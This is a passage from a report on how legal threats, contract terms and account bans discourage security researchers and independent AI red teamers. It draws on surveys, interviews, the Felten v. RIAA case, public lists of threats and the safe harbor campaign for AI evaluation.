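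Some of the accounts help explain why researchers give up so much to avoid a lawsuit that might cost them little in damages. One participant, who received legal threats over research done in graduate school, expected to be "sued into oblivion" and was too frightened to eat. Another emailed people to warn them of a security incident, and armed police arrived in response. At least one participant spent many months in custody. *Above the Parapets* mentions more than one whose criminal conviction was later overturned. All of these harms belong in *C*₂, the cost of a lawsuit in the inequality set out earlier, or in the separate term for threats. Some of these events may be decades old, however, and they are a poor guide to what a researcher risks under the current charging policy.

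In other cases the researcher did not make the decision. One participant described a university that shut down entire research programmes under political pressure and laid off the researchers, which the participant called "incredibly cowardly". A survey that asks researchers about their own fear could miss such a closure, because the people who lost their jobs may have been willing to continue. According to *Above the Parapets*, vulnerability research has the longest history of legal risk, but the situation is now getting worse in social computing, which includes research on how online platforms treat their users. Participants in that field described threats from powerful people who disliked their findings.

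Many of the written comments in the 2017 survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues describe what happened to a finding, though they are much shorter than an interview. The table includes the destroyed notes, the flaw kept for a decade, and other examples. The right-hand column is partly inferred because most of the comments are only a few words long.

| What the respondent did | What became of the finding |
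|---|---|
| Avoided products from companies that threaten researchers | There was nothing to find out about, because the respondent never looked |
| Destroyed their notes | Lost, unless someone else discovers the same thing |
| Kept a vulnerability for a decade | Known to the researcher but not to the product's users |
| Removed files from a research group's website | No longer public, though earlier visitors may have copies |
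| Left out the name of the product | Public, but the product's users may not realise that it concerns them |
| Gave the data anonymously to a journalist | Possibly public, without the researcher's name |

One comment in the San Diego survey describes a case where, after a legal threat, the researchers did not disclose the vulnerabilities and the vendor took no action. This left the vendor's customers with flaws they had not been warned about.

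Anonymous release can also leave a company no time to fix a flaw before it becomes public. More than fifty experts, including Schneier, signed a statement that accompanied Hall and Adams's report. As quoted in CircleID's *Experts Urge Support for Security Researchers, Call a Stop to Intimidation Efforts* (2018), they argued that fear of legal retribution encourages researchers to publish new flaws anonymously instead of first coordinating with the company. It is unclear from the San Diego comments whether the researchers who published anonymously had told the company first, so the comments support only the part of the argument about anonymity.

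### Stockpiles and offers to buy them

Some of the researchers Park and Thomas interviewed had stockpiled vulnerabilities because they feared the legal consequences of reporting them. Unlike destroying one's notes, stockpiling leaves a collection of unpatched flaws that someone else could steal, buy or extort from the researcher.

One participant said that a mysterious person had offered a large sum for their stockpile and their silence. The participant refused, but admitted, "I did think about it though," because the money would have been enough to move their whole family to a better neighbourhood. According to *Above the Parapets*, three participants described such approaches, and some could not identify who made the offer. Park and Thomas treat this as a national security issue because hostile states also buy vulnerabilities.

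A researcher who finds a flaw in a hostile vendor's product may receive a lawyer's letter for reporting it, but could become rich by selling it. The participant who turned down the money described the choice as an ethical debate, which suggests that conscience, more than law, kept those flaws off the market. The accounts don't establish that legal fear is the main reason people stockpile flaws, since someone might also keep one for later research or because it is valuable.

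*Above the Parapets* states that stockpiling is happening "at scale", but the study's design cannot support that claim. Three of the 36 people interviewed received offers from buyers, and Park and Thomas had selected the group because its members had experienced legal risk. Interviewers also cannot easily check how many flaws a person holds or how serious they are. The accounts are good evidence that stockpiles exist and that buyers look for them, which is worrying even without an estimate of how many there are.

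### Contract terms at the top of the list

Participants named contract law far more often than any other source of legal risk. The CFAA came second, followed by Section 1201 of the DMCA, defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Pisaniello and colleagues explain that essential research often risks breaching the terms of service of the system under study. Some terms restrict what researchers may report as well as how they may test. One participant pointed out that real attackers would ignore the terms, so such restrictions mainly hold back people who mean no harm.

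The risks are ranked by how often people mentioned them, not by how severe they are. Almost anyone who studies an online service has to accept a contract, but few will face a criminal charge. The order also depends on who took part. The Computer Misuse Act mainly concerns people with some connection to Britain, so its fifth place does not mean it is milder than the laws ranked above it.

Hall and Adams's interviewees also worried about terms of service, some because they thought a breach might be a crime under the CFAA. The later study ranks contract law first as a concern in its own right. Changes in US law since 2018 may explain part of this difference, but the two teams also interviewed different people about different kinds of research, and many of the incidents in the second study happened before the law changed.

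One project can involve several of these risks. A researcher may create accounts with invented profiles to test whether a platform shows different advertisements to different kinds of people. This can break the terms of service and lead to an accusation of fraud, a problem Xiao and colleagues faced when planning their age-verification study. A promise from prosecutors not to use the CFAA would not address either risk.

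Participants were also unsure whether recent improvements would last. Many of these improvements depend on informal decisions or non-binding guidance, which a later official could withdraw. Some participants said the DMCA's temporary exemption did not always remove their concerns. A researcher planning a three-year project has to consider whether the law might change before it ends.

### Personal and institutional lawyers

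Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had suspected that university researchers were harder to intimidate because their institution's lawyers would defend them. Some universities had protected Park and Thomas's participants well against cease-and-desist letters or in court, but on balance the participants' experiences with university lawyers were more negative than positive. One participant said that these lawyers protect the university: "They are not there to protect the researcher." The interests of the university and the researcher often coincide, but a university can also avoid a dispute by having the researcher drop the work. Participants who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt better protected in industry.

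Researchers who hired their own lawyers were overwhelmingly positive about them. The lawyers reviewed drafts and dealt with companies on the researchers' behalf, and sometimes their involvement alone ended a dispute. One lawyer had lost count of the vendors that threatened a client and then backed down once a lawyer appeared. If many threats are dropped this easily, some of the research abandoned after a threat could have gone ahead after one letter from a lawyer.

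The comparison is somewhat unfair to the institutions. People who hire a lawyer choose one willing to take their side, and they need money or free help. An institutional lawyer also has to handle projects that a private lawyer might have declined. Some participants were wary of all lawyers because they expected them to cause delay or simply "say no". If a researcher drops a project to avoid consulting a lawyer, even the university's own lawyers may never hear of it.

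### Researchers who carried on

Legal risk did not stop everyone. In the San Diego survey, about 17 of the 54 respondents who had feared legal action disagreed that legal concerns had ever kept them from a target. Some of Park and Thomas's participants also persevered, and the most common reason they gave for doing such work was public service. Several felt a duty to report even vulnerabilities they had found by accident, because leaving them unrepaired could hurt people.

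Most researchers who carry on take precautions. Participants recommended getting legal advice before starting a risky project, collecting as little data as possible and using data that is already public. They also advised telling colleagues at their institution early, so that support is ready if a company complains. Some avoided all contracts, which rules out studying any system that requires an account. Others published anonymously or asked an intermediary to pass on their findings.

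Park and Thomas may have heard from more of these people than a random sample would include, because researchers who are still active are easier to find and those who are proud of having resisted a company may be more willing to talk about it. Doe and Whittaker's interviews may also overrepresent people who did not change their work after a legal threat.

### AI in the interviews

Hall and Adams published their report more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Park and Thomas conducted their interviews when chatbots were already in wide use, but the published summaries mention AI mainly as a tool for finding flaws in ordinary software. *Above the Parapets* cites Anthropic's report that it had found 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, of which only 97 had been patched at the time. Disclose.io argues that hostility towards people who report flaws becomes more dangerous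 as discovery gets faster. Neither its article nor the one by Pisaniello and colleagues describes a participant who tested an AI model for harmful behaviour or lost an account with an AI company.

The concern about contracts probably applies to AI evaluators too, but the concern about stockpiling is harder to apply to them. Few buyers would pay for evidence that a chatbot is rude in a less widely spoken language, though some could well pay for a reliable way around a model's safeguards.

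## How companies respond: permission requests, threats and lawsuits

Researchers may be wrong about how companies would react to their work, and asking the companies is one way to find out. Consent also puts a researcher in a much stronger position if the company later sues. Few researchers seem to request it, perhaps because a refusal could put the project at risk. Alongside their survey, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues arranged for researchers to ask 75 companies for permission to test a product.

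### Asking 75 companies for permission

The team chose companies that sold consumer electronics or software in the United States, from start-ups to some of the country's largest firms, and picked one popular product from each. Four established security researchers sent the requests from their own email accounts to companies the team assigned them at random. Two were professors and two worked independently, one in the United States and one in the European Union.

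The team sent each email to an employee at the company, usually a senior technical manager found on LinkedIn. The researchers asked for permission to "evaluate, alter, and potentially circumvent security mechanisms" in the product, and mentioned Section 1201 in about half of the emails. If a company didn't answer, three of the four researchers sent a registered letter to its legal department, but the American independent researcher did not. When a company asked for details, the researcher replied with a prepared description of the tests and offered to coordinate publication. The researchers ignored requests for a phone call because the team wanted every exchange in writing.

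Thirty-six companies replied, four of them only after a letter. The table shows the outcomes. The split between academics and independent researchers is calculated from the published figures.

| Outcome | Academics | Independents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Refused | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Replied but never decided | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Team ended the exchange | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| No reply | 8 | 31 | 39 |
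| Companies contacted | 38 | 37 | 75 |

The team's main comparison excludes six exchanges it had ended and 16 silent companies that had received only an email or whose letter was returned. Among the remaining 53 companies, academics got consent from 13 of 33 (39%) and independent researchers from 2 of 20 (10%). A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.028). All five refusals went to academics, but only because companies rarely answered independent researchers.

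University affiliation may not explain the whole gap. There were only two people on each side, so their individual reputations could account for some of it. Also, 15 of the academics' 33 companies had a public policy on vulnerability reports, compared with 3 of the independents' 20, and companies with a policy agreed somewhat more often. Mentioning Section 1201 in the email made no statistically significant difference. The paper gives conflicting counts for the two versions of the email, so the direction of any effect is unclear.

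Of the 15 companies that agreed, 13 set conditions. Twelve wanted advance warning of the findings, in one case at least 60 days before publication. Four wanted editorial control over the report, and two required the researcher to sign a secrecy agreement. A researcher who accepts editorial control or secrecy is safer from a lawsuit over the testing, but gives the company a way to block publication of the results.

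The Business Software Alliance had argued that almost all software companies already had processes for working with independent researchers. Only 18 of the 53 companies had a public policy, but many of the 53 mainly sold devices, so this doesn't directly test the claim. The field test shows that most companies would not give up their legal options in advance, but not that they would have sued. None of the recorded outcomes was a legal threat, and managers who ignored the emails may just have been busy. The researchers probably also got fewer agreements because of the rule against phone calls.

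Two academics and one independent researcher agreed to send requests but then withdrew. Two of the three feared retribution, because they or their staff often dealt with manufacturers and because companies funded some of their projects. A company can end a grant without suing, so this kind of pressure would not appear in a count of lawsuits. The withdrawals may also have left the study with researchers who had less to lose.

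### The Princeton paper

In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music-industry project to prevent illegal copying, challenged the public to defeat six protection technologies. Four were watermarks, which are signals hidden in the audio. A team led by Edward Felten of Princeton University took part, and a workshop in Pittsburgh accepted the team's paper for presentation in April 2001.

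On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, an executive at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and secretary of the SDMI Foundation, wrote to Felten. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, Oppenheim (2001) argued that publication would break the click-through agreement for the challenge and could lead to action under the DMCA. He urged the team to withdraw the paper and make sure the workshop's copies were destroyed. He also sent the letter to Princeton's general counsel, Felten's head of department, the workshop's programme chair and the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the chair worked.

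The workshop's general chair described the next two weeks in a court statement, *Declaration of John McHugh in Felten v. RIAA* (McHugh, 2001). He said the programme chair decided to allow the talk only if every interested party, including the RIAA, certified that it had no objection. The committee reversed that decision on 24 April and told the team it was welcome to present, but the team withdrew the paper two days later. Felten (2001) told the workshop that litigation was "costly, time-consuming, and uncertain", whatever the merits of the other side's case.

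The researchers then sued, asking a federal court to declare that they had a right to publish. The industry promised not to take action, and the team presented the paper, *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001), at a USENIX security conference in August, less than four months after withdrawing it. In November the judge dismissed the suit, comparing the researchers to "modern day Don Quixotes" who mistook windmills for giants (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA*, 2001). He ruled that feeling chilled was not enough without a real and immediate threat. The researchers decided not to appeal. Felten said they would have preferred an enforceable ruling but would take the government and the industry at their word (Electronic Frontier Foundation, *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case*, 2002).

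The judge was deciding whether a dispute still existed in November, and by then it probably did not. That has little bearing on whether the letter stopped the talk in April. The industry maintained that it never intended to sue. If so, a letter alone was enough to make the team withdraw an accepted paper. The industry's assurances also ended the case before any court ruled on whether the DMCA allowed such a paper, so the next team to receive a similar letter would have no precedent to rely on.

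Little information seems to have been lost. The defendants pointed out that the paper was already on the internet when the team withdrew it. At the November hearing, the researchers' lawyer could name only one finished item that was still unpublished, a short program the team had used against one of the technologies. The greater burden was ten months of legal work for the researchers and two universities.

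### Public lists of threats

Two websites have collected incidents like this one. The Daily Swig's *When vulnerability disclosure goes sour* dates the older list, attrition.org's *Legal Threats*, to 2009. Its founder, a security researcher known as Jericho, stopped updating it in May 2021. By then, Disclose.io had started a crowd-sourced version, *Research Threats*, using many of the same entries. On 6 July 2026, the newer list contained 75 confirmed incidents since August 2000, about three a year.

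The incidents vary widely in seriousness. The Polish train manufacturer Newag sued researchers who had reported software locks that stopped its trains from running after a competitor serviced them. Epic Games apologised for a 2003 threat on the day the story became public. In the most recent incident, in May 2026, Microsoft mentioned possible cooperation with law enforcement after a researcher published unpatched Windows flaws. It later said it did not intend to take legal action solely over legitimate research.

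The true number of threats must be much higher. Disclose.io lists only cases that became public in *disclose.io/threats*, and says that secrecy agreements, settlements and continuing threats keep other researchers quiet. Doe and Whittaker's survey alone reached about 59 people with experience of a legal threat, nearly as many as the incidents disclose.io has recorded in 26 years. A few entries inflate disclose.io's count. One dispute between the state of Missouri and a newspaper appears twice, and a complaint by the chip designer Arm was about a researcher's domain names, not a vulnerability.

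Disclose.io recommends looking up an organisation before reporting a flaw to it, and considers the lack of an entry informative. If most threats stay private, however, the lack of an entry is weak evidence at best.

The lists probably also overstate how often threats fail. In many of attrition.org's entries, the company backed down or the researcher published. Carrier IQ, for example, withdrew its threat against Trevor Eckhart in 2011 shortly after bad publicity. But cases also reach the list through publicity, so researchers who quietly comply are unlikely to appear on it. Even some of the public cases ended badly for researchers. Chris Paget pulled a talk about HID Global's radio-frequency identification technology in 2007, and attrition.org lists the research as unpublished. A British court injunction delayed a paper on flaws in Volkswagen cars by two years.

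### What rare lawsuits prove

The journalist Declan McCullagh (2002) thought the fear was overblown, asking in *How bad is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act?* whether researchers should "really be so worried" about the law. Lawsuits do seem to be rare, even compared with threats. In the San Diego survey, about one person had been sued for every twelve threatened. Similarly, 8% of those who had faced a legal threat in Doe and Whittaker's survey reported a lawsuit.

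The computer scientists Felten, Lazowska and Simons replied to McCullagh the next day in *Chilling effect of the DMCA* (2002). They accepted that the Princeton team had been unlikely to lose in court, because the DMCA's ban on the act of bypassing a lock had not yet taken effect when the team did its research. But legal consultants had told Felten's employer that losing could be enormously expensive, and two people were likely to lose their jobs if the paper appeared. In the inequality set out earlier, a very large *C*₂ can outweigh a small *p*₂. This is a good answer to the charge that the researchers were irrational, if the consultants' estimate was sound.

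A different reply is that effective deterrence would itself make lawsuits rare. The expected number of lawsuits is

*S* = *N* × *q*

where *N* is the number of projects that a company might object to and *q* is the chance that it sues over one of them. Suppose researchers carry out 1,000 such projects and companies sue over 0.2% of them. The result is two lawsuits. If fear cuts the number of projects to 10 and companies sue over 20% of them, the result is again two. In the first case companies are tolerant, and in the second they are so aggressive that hardly anyone dares to test their products. A company that can also close a researcher's account, as AI developers can, has even less need to sue.

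People learn nothing from the count if they would take a high number as proof that companies are aggressive and a low number as proof that researchers are frightened.

Some evidence about *N* comes from the San Diego team, which found well over a thousand people in recent archives of vulnerability mailing lists, so conventional security research had clearly not stopped. Companies make only a few public threats a year, so they probably sue over a very small share of published work. But researchers choose what to publish partly by how safe it seems, so *q* could be much higher for the projects they abandon.

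There is also evidence that researchers hold back findings even when no one has sued them. In 2005 Felten and Alex Halderman knew about problems with XCP, copy-protection software on Sony BMG music CDs, almost a month before the news became public. In a request for a DMCA exemption, quoted on Freedom to Tinker, they said that they had delayed publication to consult lawyers, leaving millions of consumers at risk for weeks longer than necessary. They had an interest in stressing the harm because they were seeking an exemption. Neither public list includes the episode.

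Companies' records would help most in estimating *q*. A company could disclose how many uninvited vulnerability reports it received, how many it passed to its lawyers, and how many led to a threat or a lawsuit. The figures would need to separate academics from independent researchers, and routine reports from work that researchers say they avoid. If companies almost never threatened anyone even over that work, the fear would be exaggerated.

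If fear of being sued is reducing research, a manufacturer's promise not to sue should increase research on its products relative to similar products without such a promise. If researchers already considered the manufacturer harmless, little should change. The promise would have to come without a new bug bounty, because otherwise the money might explain the increase. A company with many products could run a cleaner test by randomly choosing which ones to cover first.

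An increase would show that fear had been holding research back, but not that the fear was accurate. Even if McCullagh is right that researchers overestimate the danger, the research would still be lost. The accuracy of the fear matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If companies rarely sue, they may give up little by clearly and publicly promising not to, and that may be enough to bring researchers back. If they often would sue, few will make that promise voluntarily, and researchers will need legal protection.

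## What AI evaluators say they avoided, delayed or kept quiet

The claim that AI companies' rules deter evaluators comes mainly from Longpre and colleagues, who published their call for a safe harbor in March 2024. Most of the 23 authors worked at American universities, and several had already published attacks on AI models. They had firsthand experience of this work, but they also wanted companies to change their policies. Several later talks, briefs and reports repeat their account, but there is little independent evidence.

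### Six themes without numbers

The paper's evidence about researchers' behaviour is a table of six themes from the authors' informal discussions with each other and with colleagues. The table gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether one person or everyone mentioned a habit. It also doesn't separate what people had done themselves from what they believed others were doing.

According to the table, many researchers start only after someone else has done similar work, and then model theirs on that precedent. This delays and narrows research, because people repeat tests that resemble published ones, which seem safe, and don't try new kinds until someone is willing to take the risk. But researchers also copy earlier work for ordinary reasons, such as making their results comparable.

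Some researchers share findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce and delays disclosure, especially of the most sensitive flaws. The paper attributes much of this to a lack of guidance. Researchers don't know whether they should publish their findings, their methods or the attacks themselves, and some may share too much as a result. Academic competition also discourages researchers from keeping findings private. In an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) mentioned academics who wanted to post on Twitter before anyone could scoop them.

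The table also describes an incentive to study less important risks, for instance by choosing a harmless prompt attack over an offensive one, or text over images. Longpre and colleagues mention repercussions from the research community as well as from companies. Criminal law can also limit work with images. The paper acknowledges that deliberately generating some kinds of content is illegal in certain jurisdictions, even for red teaming, and a company can't waive that. A researcher who avoids such images may simply be obeying the law.

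Researchers may prefer downloadable models such as Meta's Llama for reasons other than fear of a ban. Closed services rarely let them examine a model's internal workings, for example, or keep a copy that doesn't change halfway through a study. The paper discusses these needs under a separate theme, so it gives two explanations for the same choice. Downloading also doesn't remove every contractual risk, since Llama 2's licence ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of intellectual property litigation.

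Some researchers were probably more afraid than others. In the October talk, Longpre said that many researchers with connections to elite labs were doing excellent safety work, while less elite researchers were afraid of breaking terms of service, losing their accounts and spoiling their chances of a job at the companies. The 2024 paper reports a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. This is consistent with the San Diego field test, where companies answered academics far more often than independent researchers. The inequality set out earlier does not include lost job prospects, and promises not to sue or ban researchers would not remove that risk.

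The themes may understate the problem because, as Longpre and colleagues warn, the discussions left out researchers who had given up or couldn't get access to the companies they wanted to evaluate. The themes may also overstate it, because the participants went on to propose a remedy. Without counts, there is no way to tell which error is larger.

### Suspended accounts

Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended researchers' accounts: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney did so most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many accounts the companies suspended, what the researchers had been testing or whether they got their access back.

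In the one public case, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, an artist, reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. He quickly lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company made it hard to open new accounts by blocking credit cards and email addresses. Southen later co-authored the safe harbor paper.

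A company penalised an evaluator in this case, but Marcus and Southen published anyway. If the penalty deterred anyone, it deterred others who heard about it. They might also have read Midjourney's terms, in which the company told users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". An evaluator who reproduces a protected image to prove that a model can generate it might reasonably worry about that sentence.

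Longpre and colleagues also say that many researchers were hesitant to red-team OpenAI's models even though enforcement was often lax. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, similarly thought that enforcement rates "seem to be quite low". Neither source gives a rate, which would require knowing how many researchers had broken a usage policy and kept their accounts. The companies' own records might not show this because, as Harrington and Vermeulen point out, a safety researcher and a malicious user look the same to a developer.

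Harrington and Vermeulen studied six developers through documents and interviews, mostly in March and April 2024. Their examples of suspended researchers come from Longpre and colleagues, and they cite the safe harbor campaign's website for their statement that the law had caused "some unease amongst researchers". Because the two publications share some of their evidence, they are not fully independent confirmations of fear among researchers.

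The Mozilla-supported report is more useful on other obstacles, such as cost. Evaluators often need to send a model many automated prompts, which can be expensive on a commercial service. OpenAI donated $1.25 million in credits to a US research programme for work that included safety and evaluations, but the credits Anthropic donated were not for model safety research. An evaluator without funding may decide against testing a closed model before considering its terms.

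The report also describes a large public red-teaming exercise at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, for which Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models. The organisers arranged special access so that participants would not be banned for inappropriate prompts. Participants worked on secure laptops, and the event had a procedure for disclosing flaws. So companies could suspend their usual enforcement for a controlled group, though it would be harder to do the same for strangers working from home.

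### Signatures and speeches

In March 2024, the group behind the safe harbor paper also published an open letter asking companies to protect independent evaluation. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), the group's brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

The signatures record support for a policy. They don't show that 350 people had dropped or changed a project, because someone who had never feared a ban could sign on behalf of colleagues, and an advocate could sign without ever having tested a model. Some evaluators might also have declined to sign because they hoped to work for one of the companies. The number is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for how many people the terms deterred. It also can't be turned into a percentage, since nobody knows how many people read the letter and decided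 not to sign.

On 28 October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held an online workshop on independent evaluation. Many speakers agreed that evaluators needed more legal and technical protection, according to a summary from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Deb Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face.

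According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on the law of security research, told the workshop that real examples of chilled research would be very helpful in arguing for legal protection. A prominent supporter of that protection therefore still wanted better examples more than seven months after the open letter. There may have been few, or the people who had them may not have been willing to talk in public. Some of the safe harbor authors also took their case to the US Copyright Office.

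Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had worked on attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data, and on others that copied part of a commercial model. He said there was no settled procedure for reporting such flaws, especially when one affected every company that built products on the same model. His own procedure was to write a paper and post it online. Uncertainty about the rules had not stopped him from publishing, but he was a well-known researcher at a major AI company, so his case is weak evidence of how a doctoral student would behave.

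### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of AI evaluators about account bans or legal risk. The more recent evidence consists of reports from a few individuals and studies designed to answer other questions.

The clearest account from an evaluator is in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 22 people who created or reused collections of prompts for testing language models. One, a doctoral student in the United States, said OpenAI had banned their lab after flagging it for breaking the usage terms. The lab's study required generating and evaluating harmful content. This may be one of the anonymous OpenAI cases that Longpre and colleagues knew about.

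Alvarado Garcia and colleagues mention the ban while discussing how researchers use commercial models to judge whether another model's answers are harmful. Red teamers often produce far too many answers for people to read, so they have a strong model grade them. A researcher who tests only downloadable models may still send harmful text to a company's servers at this stage. Switching to a downloadable target, the workaround Longpre and colleagues describe, therefore protects an evaluator only if no company can cut off access to the grading model either.

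One ban among 22 interviewees is too weak a basis for estimating how many red teamers have been banned. The interviews were about how people define harm and build their datasets, and the team's published list of themes has no entry for legal risk or bans, so other participants may have had similar experiences that never came up. The team found participants through published work and invited the most downloaded and cited researchers first, so people who had left the field had almost no chance of taking part. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students, who may well be thinking about jobs at the companies whose models they test.

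Other recent studies address the question less directly. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with red teamers about their methods, tools and ideal workplace. Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. They found substantial differences in how strict and specific the restrictions were, and identified difficulties for security researchers, computational social scientists and psychologists. Their analysis confirms that researchers still had reason to be unsure, but it doesn't cover how researchers responded. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, likewise write that AI researchers "remain at risk" because of unclear and inconsistent policies.

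A proper survey would be feasible. Zelin's *Highly nuanced policy is very difficult to apply at scale* surveyed researchers of online extremism about platforms removing their accounts and content. For AI, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues have shown how to build a list of people to ask. They searched public collections of datasets and papers, found 107 suitable practitioners, invited 76 and interviewed 22. At the same response rate, a short questionnaire sent to all 107 would get about 31 answers. The margin of error would be roughly 15 percentage points either way, before allowing for differences between those who replied and those who didn't. The survey could reuse the San Diego question about leaving a target alone, but it would miss people who had never published.

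Another first-person account comes from a security researcher, known online as log4j, who was using AI as a tool. On 23 October 2026 log4j announced that OpenAI had closed their account, which held about $500 in credit, for "cyber abuse". Two days earlier log4j had published an analysis of the software in their own Samsung television, made with help from OpenAI's tools. OpenAI restored the account eleven days after the ban and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

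An OpenAI engineer said that such blocks were mostly accidental and that the company did not forbid reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works). Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, found that other users had received warnings or restrictions, and that people doing this work were moving to models they could run without an account. This move in response to enforcement supports part of what Longpre and colleagues said about downloadable models. It also suggests that clear rules are not enough to reassure people. If a company's automated systems ban people for permitted work, a cautious user has reason to avoid anything similar.

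None of these people was testing an AI model for harmful behaviour. An unknown evaluator, without log4j's public following and press coverage, might wait longer than 11 days for an apology or never get one.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, launched a safe harbor for good-faith AI research on 20 January 2026. In its announcement, HackerOne (2026) said that legal ambiguity "can slow responsible research" but gave no survey results, cases or figures. Organisations that adopt the safe harbor promise to treat such research as authorised, to refrain from legal action, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support a researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. These promises cover only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls.

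HackerOne sells testing services, so it has a commercial reason to present legal ambiguity as a serious problem and its framework as the solution. The announcement also doesn't mention account suspensions. An exemption from the terms might prevent them, but log4j's experience suggests that an automated system could still close an account by mistake. HackerOne could provide better evidence by publishing the number of AI flaws that researchers reported to each organisation before and after it adopted the framework. It would need to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of any new rewards.

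Companies have offered more access by invitation. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their labs with privileges like those of employees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The same paper warns that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that even invited evaluators need legal protection, because otherwise they have an incentive to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. Such deterrence would be hard to detect, since the study would still be published and readers couldn't tell what the evaluator had left out. But the argument is based on incentives and a citation to an earlier paper, not on evaluators' accounts of changing their work.

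### The published attacks on closed models

The strongest evidence against a large chilling effect comes from the paper by Longpre and colleagues that claimed there was one. They cite about 20 studies in which outside researchers found weaknesses in released AI systems, and they say the terms of popular systems forbid much of this work. The studies include work on less widely used languages, image generators and services that let customers retrain a company's model. The work on languages resembles the test that the evaluator in the opening example was afraid to run.

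The researchers put their names to these studies, so they presumably expected little retaliation or thought the benefits were worth the risk. Hall and colleagues say papers about attacks are common at security conferences, though they were more controversial in the past. A doctoral student can build a career on such a paper, so the benefit, *B* in the inequality, can be large.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified 107 red-teaming datasets and code collections, which gives a rough idea of how much red teaming has been published. Of these, 39 came from universities alone, 34 from universities working with industry, 19 from industry alone and 15 from open-source communities. They searched only for work on language tasks and left out security exploits and systems that handle images, so the full literature is larger. But their count doesn't separate work on closed models from work on downloadable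 ones, and some of the industry projects may have had a developer's permission.

All this makes it very hard to argue that terms of service have stopped independent red teaming. It is much weaker evidence against smaller effects, because dropped studies leave no record. Suppose evaluators plan 100 studies one year and publish them all. The next year they plan 200 but drop a third out of fear. They still publish about 133, so the literature grows by a third despite the loss. Interest in language models has grown so quickly that it could easily hide a real loss in the same way.

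The total also shows little about which topics, models or people are missing. If researchers wait for someone else to go first and then stay close to that precedent, as Longpre and colleagues report, the literature should be large but narrow, and there are some signs that it is. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked on single exchanges with a model and three on longer conversations. Some who reused existing datasets complained that many prompts were nearly identical.

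Ordinary research habits can also explain this narrowness. Reusing a dataset saves work and makes results easier to compare, while longer conversations are harder to study. One participant mostly chose prompts about illegal activity over a milder topic, fake news about celebrities, because they seemed more important. Neither a gap in the literature nor a large total is therefore good evidence of whether researchers were afraid.

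A better test would compare topics across the two types of model. Suppose a search of published studies found the following numbers, which are also invented.

| Topic | Studies of closed models | Studies of downloadable models |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60 | 40 |
| Sensitive | 20 | 40 |

If researchers chose downloadable models only because they were cheaper or easier to inspect, the split should be about the same for both topics. At 60 to 40, closed models would account for 36 of the 60 sensitive studies, but here they account for only 20. The shortfall of 16 would suggest that something about closed models discourages work on sensitive topics in particular. Researchers may fear a ban, or closed models may refuse sensitive requests more reliably, which leaves less to publish.

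Changes in company policy could help separate these explanations. After reading an early draft of the safe harbor paper, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still somewhat unclear. If fear of a lawsuit had been holding researchers back, sensitive studies of OpenAI's models should then have become more common relative to studies of models from developers that promised nothing new. If they did not, researchers may have been more worried about losing their accounts, which the legal promise did not protect, or not very worried to begin with.

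## How the US Copyright Office judged the AI researchers' evidence

In 2024 several of the safe harbor authors submitted evidence to the U.S. Copyright Office supporting a proposal to exempt some AI research from Section 1201, the ban on bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, its head as Register of Copyrights, called the research socially important and found that it probably didn't infringe copyright. She still recommended refusing the exemption, because the evidence didn't show that Section 1201 was what had held researchers back.

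### How to win an exemption

Section 1201 can block lawful uses of copyrighted works as well as piracy, so Congress created a procedure for granting temporary exemptions every three years. Anyone may propose one. The Register of Copyrights takes written comments, holds hearings, consults NTIA (the agency whose working group ran the 2016 disclosure survey) and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who issues the final rule.

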